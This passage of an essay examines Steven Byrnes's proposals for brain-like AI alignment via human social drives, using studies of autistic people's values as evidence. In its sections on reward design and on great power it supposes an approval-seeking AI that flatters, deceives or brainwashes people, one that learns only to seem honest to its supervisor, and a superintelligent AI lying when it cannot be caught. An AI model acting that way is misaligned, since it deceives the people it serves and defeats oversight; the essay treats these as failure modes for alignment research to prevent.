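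Byrnes cites feral children and Romanian orphans as examples of a different upbringing with typical rewards. Their development suggests that rewards aren't enough either, but these children suffered terrible deprivation, and an AI's upbringing might be strange without being cruel. A milder comparison is between people raised in very different cultures and religions, who reach systematically different ideas of a good life, presumably from much the same innate rewards.

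#### Could an AI just learn human values from human culture?

The other commenter thought that values are mostly cultural concepts, and that an AI that learned from human culture would absorb them instead of inventing its own. If culture explains why autistic people have ordinary values, that seems to support this view.

An AI could learn from ten thousand novels that betrayal is wrong and use that knowledge only to predict what people will do. In Byrnes's theory, children adopt their culture's values because they want the approval of people they admire, so culture can't instill values without that reward. Autistic children may have somewhat less of it, but their social anxiety suggests that many have plenty, so they can't show how culture would affect a mind that had none.

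### The same home can be a different upbringing

Autistic and non-autistic children may take in different parts of their upbringing, even though the table makes it look the same. For example, two sisters whose mother has told them never to lie might hear her say, at dinner with their aunt, that the aunt's dreadful soup is delicious. One sister notices their parents exchange a smile and learns that some lies are kind. The other, who is autistic, is looking at her spoon and misses the smile, so she learns only the rule against lying.

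If autistic children absorb less of what people around them teach and still end up with ordinary values, those values are more robust than they first appear, because they develop even when both social reward and learning from others are reduced. But parents may also notice what an autistic child has missed and explain it to her. She would then get more deliberate moral teaching than a non-autistic sister, which could make up for a weaker social reward.

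How well autistic people's values survive could depend on where they grow up. Byrnes thinks that Western industrialised societies rely on explicit instruction much more than most cultures do, and that children elsewhere learn mainly by watching. An autistic child who misses much of what other children learn by watching might do better where adults spell out the rules. If so, studies in London or Boston could overstate how well autistic people's values would survive in other places. Settling this would require research in those places.

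### What kind of childhood would an AI have?

Byrnes thinks that giving an AI human social drives and then raising it in a loving family would probably work, but he doubts that it would be practical. If the AI could learn 1,000 times as fast as a person, it could get through the equivalent of 20 years of experience in about a week. Thousands of hours of ordinary conversation would take far longer, and developers who skipped it would get ahead of those who didn't.

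Byrnes suggests that the AI could learn mostly by watching videos, perhaps with labels showing which characters it should admire. But he writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that videos could supply Sympathy Reward, since an AI can feel sorry for a character in a film, but not Approval Reward, since the character can't think well of the AI. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* describes Approval Reward as strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. He would therefore add some live conversation.

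He also thinks childhood often matters less than people expect. Children who follow their parents' rules at home may drop them after a few years in a distant city, once they find other habits suit them better. If adults' values mostly reflect their own rewards and the world they live in, childhood teaching can't be the main reason autistic adults have ordinary values. But autistic adults, like autistic children, are surrounded by people with typical social reward. An autistic woman who moves to a new city still has colleagues who will object if she cheats them.

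Byrnes makes an exception for AI, because it might take irreversible actions or rewrite its own code before later experience could change what it learned in its "childhood".

Today's large language models don't fit neatly into the table because they learn human culture from an enormous amount of human writing, without a human childhood. Byrnes argued in July 2026 that these models still get most of their abilities from imitation, not reinforcement learning. His proposals about social reward are for a different kind of AI, which nobody is known to have built.

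### Four limits on what autism can show

Social reward is only modestly reduced in autistic people on average, and much of that reduction may not be specific to social reward. An AI's programmers could leave out social reward completely, or add rewards that no human has, such as pleasure whenever their bank balance goes up. We can't infer what such an AI would value from people whose rewards differ so much less from the average person's.

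**Autistic people have the same kind of body as other people and many of the same drives.** They feel hunger, pain and fear, and most become attached to their parents as children. They also start life dependent on other people and grow up to be about as powerful as everyone else. Any of these could help produce human values.

Having a human body may help determine which things a mind treats as people. In Byrnes's theory, the social drives depend on the brain's innate detectors for other people. An AI with Sympathy Reward but poor detectors might treat people as most of us treat bacteria, and might also spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Autistic people may react to faces and touch differently from others, but they clearly recognise other humans as people.

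**The samples leave out many autistic people.** Most participants in studies of moral values and giving were speaking adults of average or above-average intelligence, mainly in rich countries. The children at special schools who made ordinary moral judgments are an exception, but their judgments of simple stories don't show how much they would give up for someone else. People who speak very little could have a much larger change in social reward, or none, and we can't find out which with a questionnaire.

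**Few studies measure reward and values in the same people.** Some researchers scan people's brains while they wait to see a smile, and others ask different people about loyalty and fairness. The studies that come closest to connecting reward and values mostly asked people about their empathy. For example, Greenberg and colleagues found that people with less affective empathy gave slightly less weight to care.

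#### Why similar averages don't settle the matter

Suppose that researchers score how much people value care from 0 to 30. Non-autistic people average 20, with a standard deviation of 5. In a group of 100 autistic people, 80 have ordinary social reward and 20 have almost none. Here are three things that could be true:

| | Average of the 80 with ordinary reward | Average of the 20 with almost none | Average of all 100 |
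|---|---|---|---|
| Care doesn't depend on social reward | 20 | 20 | 20.0 |
| Care depends on social reward | 20 | 17 | 19.4 |
| Care depends on social reward, but something else raises it in the other 80 | 21 | 16 | 20.0 |

In the second case, people with almost no social reward score 3 points lower, a substantial loss of 0.6 standard deviations. But the average for all autistic people falls by only 0.12 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to detect a gap that small four times out of five. The larger of the two questionnaire studies of autistic adults' values had 307 autistic participants.

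In the third case, the averages are identical, so even a million participants wouldn't reveal the problem. The "something else" could be being bullied, which made people more concerned about cruelty.

If researchers could tell which autistic people had almost no social reward, they could compare the 20 with the 80 directly. About 140 autistic people would be enough to detect the 3-point gap four times out of five. In practice the study would need more people, because no current test measures a person's social reward that accurately. Still, we would learn more from a modest study that measured both social reward and values than from a huge one that measured only values.

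Byrnes needs similar data for his own work. In his July 2026 notes, he plans to study how differences in the strength of innate drives lead to different adult personalities. He thinks genes explain much of what motivates adults, though culture matters too, and he says there is no detailed account yet of how genes have this effect.

### Which human rewards would Byrnes give to an AI?

Byrnes doesn't want to copy human nature exactly. In his July notes, he imagines that someone has built a powerful brain-like AI and asked him what rewards to give it. Besides Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, he describes two drives that people have towards enemies. "Schadenfreude Reward" makes an enemy's suffering pleasant, and "Provocation Reward" makes people want to pick fights.

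Byrnes would leave out both drives towards enemies. Programmers might do this by making the AI regard everybody as a friend. He thinks it could still stand up to bullies, because sympathy for their victims could lead it to plan how to stop them. But he isn't certain that spite can be removed without side effects. If empathy works by simulating other people's feelings, as he believes, an AI that had never felt spite might be bad at understanding a spiteful person. It might need a little spite, or need it only during training.

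He would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward because he thinks each would be dangerous without the other. An AI that wanted only to increase pleasure and reduce suffering might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward should make it respect what people want for themselves. But an AI that wanted only approval might flatter people, deceive them or brainwash them into adoring it.

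The balance between the two rewards also matters, because Sympathy Reward will overwhelm everything else if it is too strong and do nothing if it is too weak. Byrnes reasons that some setting in between must work, but he doesn't know which. Studies of autistic people would be more useful here if they measured the two rewards separately, because they could then show what happens to people's values when the balance varies within the human range.

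#### Honesty from a dislike of confusion

Byrnes especially wants an AI that tells people the truth about the dangers of AI, even when they would prefer to hear something else. He describes two ways a person can come to take pride in something. A man might become a proud wine expert because wine experts impress the people he admires, or because he loves wine.

The first way seems risky for honesty. Suppose an AI wants the approval of a supervisor called Hugh. Hugh will approve of some honest answers and also of some answers that only seem honest. All that these answers have in common is that Hugh liked them, so the AI will probably learn to *seem* honest to Hugh. Byrnes therefore prefers the second way:

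1. The programmers make confusion unpleasant for the AI and understanding pleasant.
2. The AI enjoys hearing people explain things clearly, and comes to admire them.
3. Approval Reward makes it want to be the kind of AI that those people would admire, so it takes pride in finding out the truth and sharing it.

A dislike of confusion isn't enough without the last step, because a con artist also benefits from understanding the world. Byrnes bases the idea largely on himself, as he thinks his own dislike of confusion made him scrupulously honest and keen to share what he works out. He is unsure how the second step works in the brain and calls the arrangement "crazy and convoluted", but he is encouraged that studying humans gave him an idea he would never have had otherwise.

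Something similar could explain moral concern in some autistic people. A boy who dislikes inconsistency might come to admire a teacher who applies the same rules to everyone, and then take pride in being fair himself. His fairness would come mostly from a nonsocial reward, but he would still need some Approval Reward to feel proud of it.

The evidence on lying gives this idea little support. If a love of order reliably produced honesty, we would expect autistic people to lie less than others, and in everyday situations they don't seem to. But disliking disorder isn't the same as disliking confusion, and nobody has tested whether people who hate being confused are more honest.

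#### Does a safe AI need human-like motives at all?

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives don't have to be especially human, as long as they produce safe behaviour in every situation where the AI could actually do something dangerous. If that is right, we could worry less about whether an AI's honesty resembles a person's and more about whether it is reliable. But the essay accepts that an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that is compatible with its principles.

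### Would these values survive great power?

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether Approval Reward would keep working in an AI far more powerful than the people around it. He presents his doubts as an argument between an imaginary pessimist and an imaginary optimist.

The pessimist starts from Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feels ashamed. He imagines this because it could really happen. A superintelligent AI might be certain that nobody would ever catch it, and then nothing would hold it back. On this view, Approval Reward makes people cooperate only when they are roughly equal in power and can shame each other.

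The optimist replies that people also care what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and nobody can gain anything by deceiving a cartoon character. Besides, Byrnes worries about lying even when the other person wouldn't much mind, and he hardly worries about annoying people by publicly disagreeing with them when he is confident he is right. So his greatest fear seems to be failing to live up to his own picture of himself.

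The pessimist suspects that this kind of pride fades unless real people sometimes approve or disapprove. People can start to behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and in Byrnes's view stayed "pretty sane and humble". Lee is only one example, his political opponents might well dispute that description, and Byrnes admits that Lee's power wasn't absolute. Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the motives behind them develop in the right way.

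Sharing games create a tiny imbalance of power. Typical adults give about half as much when the other player can't refuse the offer, so much of their apparent fairness depends on that power to refuse, although some generosity remains. In a London experiment, autistic adults gave more than other adults to people they barely knew, who also couldn't refuse. This might mean that autistic adults' generosity depends less on what others can do to them, but the experiment didn't include a version in which recipients could refuse.

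The autistic people in Brazil who privately turned down money from No Dogs and Cats are a little more encouraging, since they had no observer to impress. But making a choice in private is very different from having power. The researchers still had a record of every choice, and after the experiment other people could still stop the participants, punish them or refuse to be their friends.
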